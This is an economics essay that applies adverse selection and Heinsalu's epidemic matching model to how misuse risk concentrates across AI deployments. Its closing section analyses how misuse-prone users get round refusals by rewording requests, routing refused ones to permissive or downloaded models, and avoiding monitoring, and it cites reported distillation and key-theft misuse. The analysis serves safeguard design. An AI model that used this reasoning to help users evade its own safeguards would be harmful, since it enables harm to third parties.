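# Adverse selection in matching markets and the concentration of risk in AI deployments

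## Adverse selection, matching and the AI deployment market

Adverse selection, an idea from the economics of insurance, occurs when people know more about their own risk than the other side does and riskier people are more eager to take part. The average participant is then riskier than the average person. Health insurance is the usual example, since people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy it, but economists have also applied the idea to lending, used cars and hiring. It may also apply to AI. People who want to do harm with an AI model may be more eager than others to get access to certain models, and the companies that run those models have to decide whom to serve without knowing who intends harm.

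### Two groups and one premium

Suppose an insurer offers 100 people health cover for a year. Fifty are low-risk, with expected claims of $400 each, and fifty are high-risk, with expected claims of $1,000 each. Most people will pay extra to avoid uncertainty, so say the low-risk will pay up to $500 and the high-risk up to $1,250. The insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to charge everyone the same price. To break even, it charges the average expected claim, $700.

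The low-risk people won't pay $700 for cover worth $500 to them, so they leave. The remaining fifty cost the insurer $1,000 each, so the premium rises to $1,000, and they keep paying it. Half the people have lost their insurance, although the insurer could have covered them at a profit for $450 if it had known who they were.

Whether the low-risk people stay depends on the fraction of people who are high-risk. If that fraction is *h*, the break-even premium is 400 + 600*h* dollars. The low-risk people stay if the premium is at most $500, which requires *h* to be at most one sixth. With ten high-risk people in the hundred, the premium is $460 and everyone stays. With twenty, it is $520, so all eighty low-risk people leave and the premium rises to $1,000.

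The best-known version of the argument, in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good or "lemons" but buyers don't, so both kinds sell at one price, and the owners of good cars would rather keep them. Akerlof also gave an example in which trade stops. Quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* in that range, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers would also overpay at any higher price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

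Real insurance pools sometimes collapse this way. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, describe what happened after Harvard University began in 1995 to pay the same dollar amount towards every employee health plan, instead of subsidising the most generous one. The extra charge for a family on the generous plan rose from about $500 a year to about $1,000, and then to more than $2,000. Enrolment fell from 20% of employees to 15% and then 9%. The people who left were about five years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money two years running, and the university and the insurer closed it.

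Cutler and Zeckhauser also studied Massachusetts state and local employees. Of the people who left the generous plan there for a cheaper one, 43% had been in the lowest quarter of its spenders, while those who moved the other way came about evenly from all four quarters. The generous plan therefore grew riskier mainly because healthy people left it. This matters for AI because a pool can become more dangerous when safer members leave, even if no dangerous ones join.

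Three conditions produce the result. First, risk is hidden. An insurer that could see it would charge the two groups differently and keep both. Second, riskier people are more eager to take part. Otherwise, a higher premium would drive out safe and risky people alike. Third, everyone gets the same terms, either because the insurer can't tell people apart or because a law or an employer requires one price. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, in *The IO of selection markets*, call buyers adversely selected if their average expected cost is higher than the average for everyone in the market.

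### Moral hazard and advantageous selection

Moral hazard, which is easy to confuse with adverse selection, occurs when a party takes less care because others bear part of the cost. For example, a driver who was no riskier than anyone else might stop locking the car after buying theft insurance. Similarly, a company might stop checking its AI system's work because its customers will pay for most of the mistakes. Keeping out a fixed set of risky people does not prevent this, because the risk comes from conduct that anybody might take up on the same terms.

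Adverse selection and moral hazard look the same in claims data, because either one makes people with more insurance cost more to cover. Einav and colleagues describe a way to separate them by comparing people who hold the same contract but faced different prices for reasons unrelated to their health. Because the contract is the same, its effect on behavior can't explain a difference in costs between the groups. If the people who bought at the higher price cost more on average, the difference comes from selection.

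Selection is sometimes advantageous, meaning that safer people take part more. Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, found this in American long-term care insurance, where cautious people were both more likely to hold a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home. There was also adverse selection in the same market, because some people knew they were high-risk and bought more insurance, but the caution of other buyers worked against it.

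Adverse selection is less common than theory might suggest. Einav and Finkelstein's *Selection in Insurance Markets* surveyed a decade of research that found it in some insurance markets and not in others. *Heterogeneity, Demand for Insurance, and Adverse Selection* (Spinnewijn, 2017) called the evidence for its importance surprisingly thin, because a person's risk often explains little of the decision to buy. Full collapses like the one at Harvard are rarer still, and Frech and Smith, who documented one in individual health insurance, described them as so far "exotic". Riskier people also do not always choose the more generous plan. According to a 2026 review, *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, they gather wherever the terms fail to reflect risk, which in Australia, Chile and Germany means the public schemes.

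People pick a health plan partly because their doctor belongs to it, and Cutler and Zeckhauser note that selection by risk fades as such reasons grow stronger. People pick an AI model out of habit, for its price, or because their employer bought it. If these reasons decide most choices, the users of one model will be about as risky as the users of another, so we should be less confident that adverse selection carries over to AI by default.

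### What a matching market adds

A matching market is one in which it matters who ends up with whom, as in hiring, marriage or the choice of a supplier. Sick people in an insurance pool affect the other members only by raising their premiums. In a matching market, participants deal with each other directly, so an employer who hires from a pool with many dishonest applicants is more likely to hire a dishonest one, whatever the wage.

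In a matching market, when careful participants leave, those who remain face worse partners immediately, without a premium having to rise first. The worse partners may then deter the next most careful group. The mix of partners people meet also depends on how active each participant is, because a person who applies for fifty jobs turns up in fifty piles of applications. It is therefore best to weight participants by their activity, as *When abstinence increases prevalence* (Heinsalu, 2019) does in its model of people looking for sexual partners.

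### The AI deployment market in late 2026

Developers train AI models, and providers run them and set the terms for their use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American companies, do both. Their customers include individuals who type into a chat window and businesses that use the models in their own work or build products on them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, announces one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work, available through a workplace version of ChatGPT, a coding tool and an interface for other companies' software. When a business builds on that interface, the provider knows the business but may know very little about its end users.

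The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produced), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer can't monitor what people do with the copies or recall them. Whoever runs a copy is in effect its provider, and may remove any restraint the developer trained into it.

Users therefore interact with a deployment, meaning a model together with its safeguards, tools, terms and permitted users. One model can have several deployments. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse. When these flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened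 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both had the same posted price. The November versions keep this arrangement, and organisations can apply for the less restricted one through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

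This market meets the three conditions to different degrees. Risk is largely hidden, and a provider often can't detect it by reading the request. Anthropic says that in advanced cybersecurity and biology work, the same query can be useful from a professional and dangerous from an attacker. Everyone gets the same terms on a general-access product, but terms differ where a provider checks who its users are. It is much less clear whether riskier users are also more eager, and settling that requires evidence about what users do.

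AI deployment also differs from insurance in who bears the losses. An insurer that attracts bad risks loses money and soon notices. When someone misuses an AI model, most of the harm falls on third parties. The provider may suffer reputational damage or end up in court, but it has no equivalent of rising premiums to show that its pool of users has changed. If anything drives cautious users away, it is more likely to be a refusal or an identity check than a price.

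### Four choices that could sort risk

Risk can gather in one deployment rather than another only if somebody is choosing. In this market there are four choices to consider.

- Users choose models. Someone planning a cyberattack might want the most capable model, or the one that refuses least, and these are often not the same. Ordinary users choose too, and a model that keeps blocking harmless work may lose them.
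- Providers choose users, by checking identities, closing accounts or limiting who may apply. Lenders face a similar decision. In the credit model of Stiglitz and Weiss, which Einav and colleagues summarise, a higher interest rate attracts borrowers with riskier projects, so a lender may do better to turn some applicants away than to charge everyone more.
- Models accept or refuse tasks. The developer's training and the provider's filters largely settle this in advance, but it happens request by request, and it can treat two requests from one person differently.
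- Agents choose counterparties. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, and some tasks involve picking a seller, a contractor or another agent to deal with. Of the four choices this comes closest to a matching market in the ordinary sense.

### Share of risk and volume of harm

Selection can make a pool riskier on average while total harm falls. In the insurance example, the average claim rose from $700 to $1,000 when the low-risk group left, but the insurer's total claims fell from $70,000 to $50,000.

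A hypothetical AI deployment receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them from misuse-prone users, people who would use the model to harm others if it complied. One in ten of those 1,000 succeeds, giving 100 harmful successes. The provider then tightens its safeguards so that only one in twenty succeeds. The new safeguards also annoy users, who take 400,000 requests elsewhere, 200 of them harmful. Of the 600,000 that remain, 800 are harmful. The harmful share of requests has risen by a third, from 0.10% to 0.13%, but the number of harmful successes on this deployment has fallen from 100 to 40.

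Whether total harm fell depends on where the other 200 users went. If they gave up, it fell by 60%. If they moved to a permissive deployment, one that refuses little, and four in five got what they wanted there, that adds 160 successes and doubles the total from 100 to 200. Each success may do less damage if the permissive model is weaker, but total harm is lower than before only if the damage per success is below three eighths of that on the original model.

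The question about AI has two parts. The first is whether selection raises the share of risk in some deployments, such as the most capable ones or the ones that refuse least. The second is whether it raises the total harm across all deployments. A provider could partly answer the first from its own records, if it can recognise misuse. Answering the second also requires knowing what people do after they leave, and if they leave for a downloaded model, there may be no provider record of what they do.

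## A matching market in which the most active carry the most risk

Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, pointed out that fear of the disease can make each new partner more dangerous by leading careful people to withdraw from the matching market. People with few partners respond to the risk by having even fewer, while people with many may cut back only slightly. They may even become fatalistic and have more, since someone who already expects to catch the disease has little to lose from one more partner. People with many partners are also more likely to be infected, so as their share of the pool grows, so does the chance that a partner drawn from it is infected.

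Heinsalu used Kremer's model to ask what happens if people want fewer partners, for instance because a school has taught them to value abstinence. In the model, partners become riskier and everybody ends up worse off. The journal version, *Promotion of (interaction) abstinence increases infection prevalence* (Heinsalu, 2021), extends the argument to campaigns for social distancing during Covid-19. The model is simple enough to solve by hand.

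### The two-type model

A fraction α_H of people are high-risk and the remaining fraction α_L are low-risk. People know their own type but not anyone else's. A fraction Y_H of the high-risk people carry the infection, as do a smaller fraction Y_L of the low-risk people. The model holds these two infection rates fixed in the short run, because behaviour can change overnight but infection rates take longer to follow. Heinsalu gives the example of a singles bar, where the mix of people changes as soon as their behaviour does.

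Each person chooses a level of activity, *i*, which is the chance of finding a partner in a given period. People meet at random, so each counts in the pool in proportion to activity, and the chance that a partner is infected is

W = (α_H i_H Y_H + α_L i_L Y_L) / (α_H i_H + α_L i_L)

W, the share of risk in the pool, is the activity of infected people divided by everyone's activity.

A person of either type gets the payoff

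iθ − ψi² − iW

Here θ is the person's taste for matching and ψ measures satiation, meaning how quickly further partners lose their appeal or become harder to find. The last term is the expected loss from infection. Heinsalu picks units in which an encounter with an infected partner causes a loss of 1 on average, so an encounter with a random partner causes an average loss of W. High-risk people have the higher θ and are therefore more active, so selection in this model is adverse.

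The marginal benefit of activity is θ − 2ψi and the marginal risk is W. People increase their activity until the two are equal, so the best choice is i = (θ − W)/2ψ, or zero if θ ≤ W. The payoff is then ψi², so as long as ψ stays the same, anyone who becomes less active also becomes worse off.

In equilibrium, the risk that people expect leads them to choose activity levels that produce that risk. At the starting point of one of Heinsalu's examples, the two types are equally common, 30% of the high-risk people and 10% of the low-risk people are infected, ψ is 0.1, θ_H is 0.31 and θ_L is 0.30. If everyone expects W, the infected share of the pool, to be 0.205, high-risk people choose an activity of 0.525 and low-risk people 0.475. The infected share is then (0.525 × 0.3 + 0.475 × 0.1)/(0.525 + 0.475), which is 0.205, as they expected. This is slightly higher than the 20% infected in the whole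 population because the riskier type is more active.

One more encounter by a low-risk person makes the pool safer, since 10% is below the pool's average of 20.5%, while one more by a high-risk person makes it more dangerous. Neither takes this into account when choosing, because each person's effect on the pool is tiny and falls on others. The same logic holds if two groups match with each other, such as men and women, except that people then respond to the risk in the other group instead of their own.

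### Why wanting less makes the pool riskier

Suppose a campaign reduces everyone's taste for matching by the same amount, *d*. If risk stays at its old level, both types reduce their activity by d/2ψ, which is a larger proportional cut for the less active type. For example, giving up one partner a year is a 10% cut for someone who has ten and a 50% cut for someone who has two.

Only proportions matter for the mix. The ratio of low-risk to high-risk activity is

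i_L / i_H = (θ_L − W) / (θ_H − W)

and subtracting the same amount from the top and the bottom of a fraction smaller than 1 makes it smaller. Low-risk people therefore make up less of the pool and W rises. The rise in W then acts like a second equal cut in taste, since what people respond to is θ − W. They reduce their activity again, W rises again, and so on, usually in smaller and smaller steps until the pool settles.

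An equal cut can have very little effect. In the example, taking 0.03 off both tastes raises W only from 0.205 to 0.207, because the two types started out so alike. A cut that falls mainly on low-risk people raises W much more. In Heinsalu's version, θ_L falls from 0.30 to 0.27 and θ_H only from 0.31 to 0.30. Low-risk activity drops by more than half, from 0.475 to 0.225, while high-risk activity drops from 0.525 to 0.375, so W rises to 0.225.

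The low-risk payoff falls from 0.023 to 0.005 and the high-risk payoff from 0.028 to 0.014. Some fall is expected, since people now enjoy each encounter less and may have found something better to do. Heinsalu therefore adds back the enjoyment each type lost, calculated at its original level of activity. Both payoffs then come to 0.019, which is still lower than before the campaign. The remaining loss comes from having riskier partners.

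It also works in reverse, with a rather odd result. In another of Heinsalu's examples the infected fractions are 60% and 10%, and the high-risk type's taste for matching rises slightly, from 0.46 to 0.47, while the low-risk type's stays at 0.45. The high-risk people want more partners and end up with fewer. Their activity falls from 0.48 to 0.44, because the low-risk people reduce theirs from 0.43 to 0.34 and W rises from about 0.36 to 0.38. (The preprint prints these two values of W the wrong way round.)

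### Riskier encounters, fewer infections

In the campaign example W, the share of risk, rises by a tenth, but total activity falls a lot. Infected people's activity, the numerator of W, falls by about a third, from 0.1025 to 0.0675.

New infections also fall. Each requires one infected partner and one uninfected partner, so their number is proportional to infected activity times (1 − W). Both factors have fallen, and their product is 36% lower than before the campaign. Both factors fall whenever a loss of taste makes both types less active and raises W, so new infections must then fall in the short run. Heinsalu writes that "infections rise" if less sociable people respond more to public messages about distancing, but in the short run of this model, the number of new infections falls even though the risk per encounter rises.

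The long run is less clear, because the reduction in new infections may be entirely among low-risk people. Suppose now that 30% of high-risk people and no low-risk people are infected, that θ_H is 1, θ_L is 0.4 and ψ is 0.5, and that the types are again equally common. W is then 0.25 and high-risk activity is 0.75, so an uninfected high-risk person catches the disease at a rate of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the low-risk people lose interest and leave, W rises to 0.30 and high-risk activity falls to 0.70, but the rate still rises to 0.21. Total new infections fall by 13%, but those among high-risk people rise by 12%. Over time this rise would increase Y_H and make the pool even worse.

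Heinsalu argues that the results grow stronger in the long run if a riskier pool raises infection rates for both types. The campaign example doesn't meet this condition. Uninfected people of both types have cut their activity by more than the risk per encounter has risen, so they catch the disease less often than before.

### When the same people can form a safe pool or a dangerous one

After the campaign, the market has an equilibrium at W = 0.225 and another in which nobody takes part. Suppose a rumour leads people to expect a risk of 0.265. Low-risk people, whose θ is now 0.27, reduce their activity to 0.025, while high-risk people reduce theirs to 0.175. The infected share of that pool is 0.275, which is higher than the rumoured risk, and at 0.275 the low-risk people leave altogether. Only high-risk people remain, so W rises to 0.30. This equals their θ, so they also see no benefit in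 taking part, and the market closes.

If the rumour had put the risk at 0.255, the resulting pool would have had a risk of 0.25, slightly better than people expected, and activity would have recovered until W was back at 0.225. The dividing line is 0.26, which is also an equilibrium, but any small error in either direction moves the pool away from it.

Kremer's condition for ruling this out is that θ_L is higher than Y_H. Low-risk people then find some activity worthwhile even if everyone else in the pool is high-risk, so they never all leave, and there is only one equilibrium. If θ_L is lower than Y_H, low-risk people who expect to meet only high-risk partners stay away, which makes their expectation correct. A second equilibrium with both types active may also exist, depending on the other parameter values.

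The market can disappear suddenly. If the campaign had reduced θ_L to 0.265 instead of 0.27, with everything else the same, there would be no equilibrium with both types active, and the market would close without any rumour. This resembles what happened to Harvard's generous health plan. Share and volume would then differ about as much as they can, since the risk of a partner is highest when nobody has one and there are no new infections. If the high-risk people had a somewhat stronger taste for matching, they would stay and meet only each other.

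Timing matters for policymakers because there are two equilibria. Kremer suggested that early public health efforts might allow a society to reach the better one. Once the careful people have left, a small improvement may not bring them back, because each would be returning to a pool of the people who stayed.

### Frictions and what they do to the mix

Campaigns for abstinence and for condoms both aim to reduce infection, but in this model they have opposite effects on the pool. Heinsalu treats prevention as a reduction in the chance of catching the disease from an infected partner, which is equivalent to a proportional reduction in both Y_H and Y_L. Treatment reduces the infected fractions directly. Either one makes encounters safer, and people respond by having more of them. In the short run, this extra activity can't make the pool as risky as before. If the risk returned to its old level,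 people would return to their old activity, and at that level of activity the risk is now lower. So W falls and both types are better off.

But lower risk per encounter doesn't guarantee fewer infections. At the starting point of the first example, condoms that reduce transmission by 10% raise activity by 21% and new infections by about 9%. Heinsalu writes that medical interventions "unambiguously cut infections" in the short run, which is true of the risk in the pool but not necessarily of new cases.

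Other researchers have found similar reversals. In the model in *Epidemics with Behavior* (Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos, 2021), making distancing easier always flattens the curve of an epidemic, while reducing transmission can raise its peak. This conflicts less than it seems to with Heinsalu, who favours medical measures over appeals to stay away from people, because Carnehl and colleagues measure how many people the disease infects, whereas Heinsalu mainly measures how risky each contact is. In *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination*, Avery, Chen and McAdams study a disease that people can catch more than once. They find that subsidising vaccines lowers the long-run infected share, but that subsidising distancing can raise or lower it, because people who take one precaution have less reason to take another.

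Frictions also differ in whom they slow down. The formula for i_L/i_H above does not contain ψ, so if finding partners becomes harder in proportion to how many a person already has, both types reduce their activity by the same percentage and the mix stays the same. Doubling ψ halves all activity and new infections but leaves W at 0.205. This exact result depends on the squared term in the payoff. Heinsalu reports that the model's main results hold for many other costs that rise faster than activity, but not when the cost is close to linear, because people then choose either as much activity as possible or none.

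A flat cost per encounter, such as a fee, works like an equal reduction in θ. It drives out proportionally more low-risk activity and so worsens the mix. A limit on activity improves the mix because it restricts the most active people first. With a limit of 0.5 in the example, high-risk people come down from 0.525 to 0.5, the pool gets safer, and low-risk people come up from 0.475 to 0.5. Total activity is unchanged, and W falls to 0.20.

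The table applies each of these to the same starting point.

| Change | Average activity | Infected share of the pool | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.5% | – |
| Taste falls by 0.03 for low-risk and 0.01 for high-risk people | 0.30 | 22.5% | −36% |
| Flat cost of 0.03 per encounter | 0.34 | 20.7% | −32% |
| Satiation doubles | 0.25 | 20.5% | −50% |
| No one may exceed 0.5 | 0.50 | 20.0% | −2% |
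| Transmission falls by 10% | 0.61 | 20.4% | +9% |

If we judged these measures by the risk of the pool alone, we would rank some of them backwards. The limit gives the safest pool but barely reduces new infections, while the uneven loss of taste gives the most dangerous pool but reduces new infections by more than a third.

Registration and identity checks often impose a one-off burden on entry. This burden is the same however active someone turns out to be, so it first drives out the people who gain least from taking part. In the example, low-risk people get a payoff of 0.0226 and high-risk people 0.0276. A burden that reduced everyone's payoff by 0.025 would therefore drive out all the low-risk people. High-risk people would still have gained from joining the old pool, but in a pool of only high-risk people their payoff is close to zero even before this reduction, so they leave too. A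 check that is less burdensome for low-risk people, or that high-risk people tend to fail, would work differently.

### Who cut back in San Francisco

The model's predictions depend on careful people cutting back proportionally more than risky ones. San Francisco in the early 1980s is a useful case because gay men there faced a sudden and very large increase in risk. Heinsalu cites work by the economist Christopher Auld showing that their average number of partners fell by a third between 1982 and 1984, while the number varied more between men and the tail of very active men got longer.

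The spread grew, which is a stronger result than the model requires. If every man had given up the same number of partners, the spread would have stayed the same, and if every man had cut back by a third, it would have shrunk by a third. The most active men therefore probably gave up fewer partners than other men did, not just a smaller proportion. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, followed the same men over time and found the same pattern. The average man reduced risky behaviour by about 5% when local prevalence rose by 10%, and high-risk men reduced theirs by less than low-risk men. Fatalism may be part of the reason. In the model in Auld (1996), *Choices, Beliefs, and Infectious Disease Dynamics*, very high-risk people take more risks as infection becomes more likely.

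McKusick, Horstman and Coates (1985), in *AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco*, surveyed 655 men in November 1983 about their sexual behavior in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier. Men who frequented bathhouses had hardly changed how often they went or how many partners they met there. The other groups reported far fewer contacts from bars, baths and parks. I put less weight on this survey than on Auld's, if only because a man who had given up bathhouses by late 1983 would no longer count as a frequent visitor.

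*The San Francisco Men's Health Study* (Winkelstein, Samuel and colleagues, 1987) provides the clearest figures on volume. Its sample was 1,034 single men, chosen at random from the part of the city where the epidemic was worst. About half of the gay and bisexual men were infected, and that share held steady from 1985 to mid-1986. Among those still uninfected, the yearly rate of new infection had fallen by about three quarters, from 18.4% in 1982–84 to 4.2% in the first half of 1986, and high-risk practices had become at least 60% less common. The harm done each year can therefore fall steeply even while the infected share of a population stays the same.

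These figures also suggest that Heinsalu's example overstates how strongly people respond to risk. In the example, a 10% reduction in transmission raised activity by 21%. If people respond to falling risk as strongly as Auld found they respond to rising prevalence, the same reduction would raise activity by about 5%, and new infections would fall by about 5% instead of rising by 9%.

When half the pool is infected, the risk that a partner is infected can at most double, even if every low-risk member leaves. In this model, doubling the risk drives low-risk people out only if a 10% rise in risk makes them cut their activity by more than 10%, and Auld's average was a 5% cut. Low-risk men responded more than the average, so this doesn't rule out a collapse. But a collapse is easier to imagine in a pool where risk is rare overall and concentrated in a small group, because the risk could then rise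 many times over if everyone else left.

People can also respond to danger without leaving. For *Behavioral Responses to Risk*, a preliminary draft, Shahid (2024) digitised more than 170,000 men's personal ads from the *Advocate*, a national gay magazine. After a city's first reported AIDS case, the number of ads there didn't noticeably change, but more of them asked for safe sex. States where this language spread most also had the largest falls in syphilis among men. In the model, people can only choose how many partners to have, so it leaves out a response that seems to have been important and that makes the pool safer.

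### What the abstinence trials can tell us

If abstinence teaching makes the pool riskier, trials might show it. Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007), in *Abstinence-only programs for HIV infection prevention in high-income countries*, reviewed 13 trials with 15,940 young Americans and concluded that the programmes neither reduced nor increased the risk of HIV. According to Heinsalu, one trial found less sex in the short term and one found more sexually transmitted disease in the short and long term. Most of the trials found no effect. Duodecim's clinical summary of the review, also titled *Abstinence-only programs for HIV infection prevention in high-income countries*, lists the number of sexual partners among the outcomes that didn't change.

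This is weak evidence against the model. The model describes what happens when a campaign changes how much people want partners, and these programmes apparently didn't change that. A trial would also tend to miss the effect even if it existed, because pupils in the programme and comparison groups may well look for partners in the same pool. If that pool got worse, both groups would be affected, and comparing them would show no difference.

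There is a little evidence on who responds to such teaching. Heinsalu cites a trial by Jemmott and colleagues among African American adolescents in which an abstinence programme reduced sex more among those who had been having less of it. The model requires this pattern, but the reduction was statistically significant only at three months, not at six or twelve.

Programmes that recommend abstinence and also teach safer sex did better. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* reports that many of them reduced risky behaviour and that none led to more sex. This fits Heinsalu's advice to favour prevention, but the programmes may simply have been better at changing behaviour, regardless of who was in the pool.

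The best support for the selection effect may come from the reverse case, where low-risk people join the pool instead of leaving it. Heinsalu cites a study by Francis and Mialon that found lower HIV rates where people were more tolerant of sexual minorities, and that attributes this partly to low-risk gay men joining the pool. This is only suggestive, because tolerance goes along with many other things that could lower HIV rates, such as better health services.

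### Several pools instead of one

Random matching is probably the model's least realistic assumption, because people look for particular kinds of partner in particular places. *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (Greenwood, Kircher and colleagues, 2019) models Malawi, where 12% of adults had HIV, and lets people search in three markets: long-term relationships, casual sex with condoms, and casual sex without. People inclined to take risks go to the third, so its HIV rate is high. This deters healthy people who are more cautious, which makes that market riskier still.

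When there are several markets, careful people can move to a safer one. Their departure from the riskiest market hurts those who stay, but leaving no longer means giving up on finding a partner. Sorting also limits the damage from further departures, because few careful people remain in a market that most of them have already left.

In an earlier version of *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, Greenwood, Kircher and colleagues (2013) found that some ways of promoting marriage seemed to raise HIV rates, because risky people joined what had been a safe pool and exposed their spouses. Heinsalu describes a later companion paper in which making marriage more attractive lowered infection. The effect seems to depend on which people a policy moves and into which market, so we can't tell whether a policy will help just from knowing that it encourages marriage.

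The Malawi model also complicates Heinsalu's preference for medical measures. Greenwood and colleagues find that male circumcision reduces HIV considerably even though circumcised men take more risks. Antiretroviral treatment barely changes the share of people infected until more than half of infected people receive it, because it keeps them alive and sexually active for longer and makes others less afraid of infection. Better condoms could raise the HIV rate by making single people more sexually active. These results are simulations fitted to Malawian data, not observed effects, but the circumcision result matches a pattern across countries that the researchers had not used in the fitting.

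### People who know they are infected

In Heinsalu's model, infected people choose their activity as if they could still catch the disease. This is reasonable if they don't know they have it, as was usual before the HIV test of 1985. Once they know, the last term of the payoff no longer applies to them. If they care only about themselves, they should become more active, and the pool should become more dangerous than the model predicts. Greenwood and colleagues made this point in their 2013 version, in which people who believe they are infected have little left to lose.

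Actual behaviour after a diagnosis seems to go the other way. *Changes of sexual risk behaviors and sexual connections among HIV-positive men* compares the behaviour of 269 men who have sex with men before and after they learned they had HIV. In the year after diagnosis, the proportion with casual partners fell from 73.0% to 45.7%, and inconsistent condom use fell from nearly 50% to less than 20%. The men reported this themselves, and illness or shock may explain some of the change, but at least part of it was probably an effort to protect other people.

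So for HIV, knowing one's own risk may weaken adverse selection, because many people who learn that they could infect others try to reduce that risk. That depends on their not wanting to do harm. Someone who joins a pool to harm others has no such reason to hold back, and wouldn't do so out of fear of infection either.

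## How misuse-prone users choose between capable and permissive models

The wish to protect others weakens adverse selection for HIV, but it won't restrain misuse-prone AI users. However, the spiral of departures depends on a part of the disease model that doesn't apply to AI.

### Why ordinary users don't catch the risk

In the AI version of the model, a user's type is whether they are misuse-prone, and their activity is the number of requests they send. The pool is all the requests that one deployment receives, and W is the share of those requests that are harmful. Users choose a deployment instead of meeting one at random, so the most similar model is the Malawi model, in which people could search in several markets.

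The last term of the payoff, iW, is the part that doesn't apply to AI users. It is the expected loss from meeting an infected partner. A novelist who uses the same model as a fraudster is no more likely to be defrauded, because the fraudster's victims are third parties who may never have used the model. If the harmful share of requests doubled, ordinary users wouldn't notice and would have no reason to leave.

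For an AI user, the payoff looks more like iθ − ψi² − ic, where *c* is the burden per request of the provider's terms, such as refusals, delays or a higher price. W affects ordinary users only if the provider reacts to it by raising *c* or closing the service to some of them. The vicious circle therefore needs an extra step, in which the provider notices rising misuse and tightens its terms. Ordinary users then leave, and the harmful share rises again. The provider can prevent this by reacting in a way that burdens misuse-prone users more than others. Infection risk can't be targeted this way, and in Heinsalu's model it burdens both types equally.

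Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse the company had found since December 2025, describes one such reaction. Chinese AI companies had been getting Claude to write out its reasoning and training their own models on the result. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and it stops new API customers from editing the text that comes before that reasoning in a conversation. Honest developers among them can't make such edits either. Anthropic also closes some markets by not serving China, Russia or Iran, which shuts out many people with harmless purposes.

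Sharing a provider with criminals still carries some risk. Anthropic describes attackers who stole customers' access keys and used them to run attacks, so that the customers were billed and the activity appeared to be theirs. This is closer to infection, since the thieves wanted the keys partly to use the same model. But it affects only customers whose keys leak, and customers can protect their keys without changing provider.

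### How many refusals a user will put up with

In a hypothetical example, suppose an answered request on a capable, guarded model is worth 10 to a misuse-prone user. A permissive model never refuses, but its answers are worth only 7 because it is less capable. If the guarded model refuses a fraction *r* of harmful requests, a harmful request to it is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average. The user switches to the permissive model once this falls below 7, which happens when *r* exceeds 1 − 7/10, or 30%. If the permissive model's answers are worth only 4, the user stays until refusals exceed 60%.

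This example uses value to the user as a rough stand-in for harm to others. If the user could not switch models, a 50% refusal rate would cut harm from 10 to 5. Because the user can switch to the permissive model, which is worth 7, harm falls only to 7, so switching undoes two of the five points of reduction, or 40%. Raising the refusal rate further has no effect on this user, who has already switched.

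Users differ in how good their alternatives are, so in practice there is no single cut-off. If the permissive model's value were spread evenly between 0 and 10 across users, a refusal rate of 50% would reduce average harm from 10 to 6.25. Refusing everything would reduce it to 5, so the 50% rate would achieve three quarters of the maximum reduction.

A user can also keep both models, trying the guarded one first and sending whatever it refuses to the permissive one. The average value is then 10(1 − r) + 7r, or 10 − 3r. The table compares this with the other two cases.

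| Harmful requests refused | Harm if the user has no alternative | Harm if the user picks one model | Harm if the user combines both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A user who combines the two models undoes 70% of the gain from refusals at every refusal rate, and no longer has a threshold for leaving the guarded model. Combining them increases harm even when the permissive model is poor. If the permissive model is worth 4 and the refusal rate is 50%, a user who has to pick one model stays with the guarded one and does harm of 5, while a user who combines them does harm of 7.

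A provider acting alone cannot reduce harm below what misuse-prone users can do with the permissive model, because they can switch to it when the provider refuses to help them. Its safeguards can therefore prevent more harm when its own model is much more capable than the permissive one.

Refusal rates should count a request as refused only if the user's later attempts also fail. Suppose a model refuses half of harmful requests and a user rewords each refused one up to twice. If the three attempts were independent, the model would refuse all three versions of only one request in eight. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request once is more likely to refuse a similar one, but a provider that measures only first attempts will still overestimate its safeguards.

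Harmful use should concentrate in the capable deployment when its safeguards are easy to get around or the permissive alternative is much worse at the task. Users should turn to the permissive model when the capable one often refuses and its refusals are hard to evade, or when the task is easy enough that a weaker model does it almost as well. Users who fear being watched also have reason to choose a downloaded model, even for requests that the capable model would answer.

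### The models attackers have used

The misuse in Anthropic's September report took place on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt at copying, no case involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable lines. Anthropic says strong safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with these two lines in cybersecurity, which is plausible. But attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse them, because Fable 5 had been on general release only since June and Mythos was open only to a small group.

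Some criminals clearly want the best model they can get. One Russian-speaking actor in the same report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen attempts to do so failed. There is also a black market in stolen keys and resold accounts, but its size is weak evidence of how much criminals value capability, because some buyers are presumably people with harmless purposes who live where Claude isn't sold or who want it cheaply.

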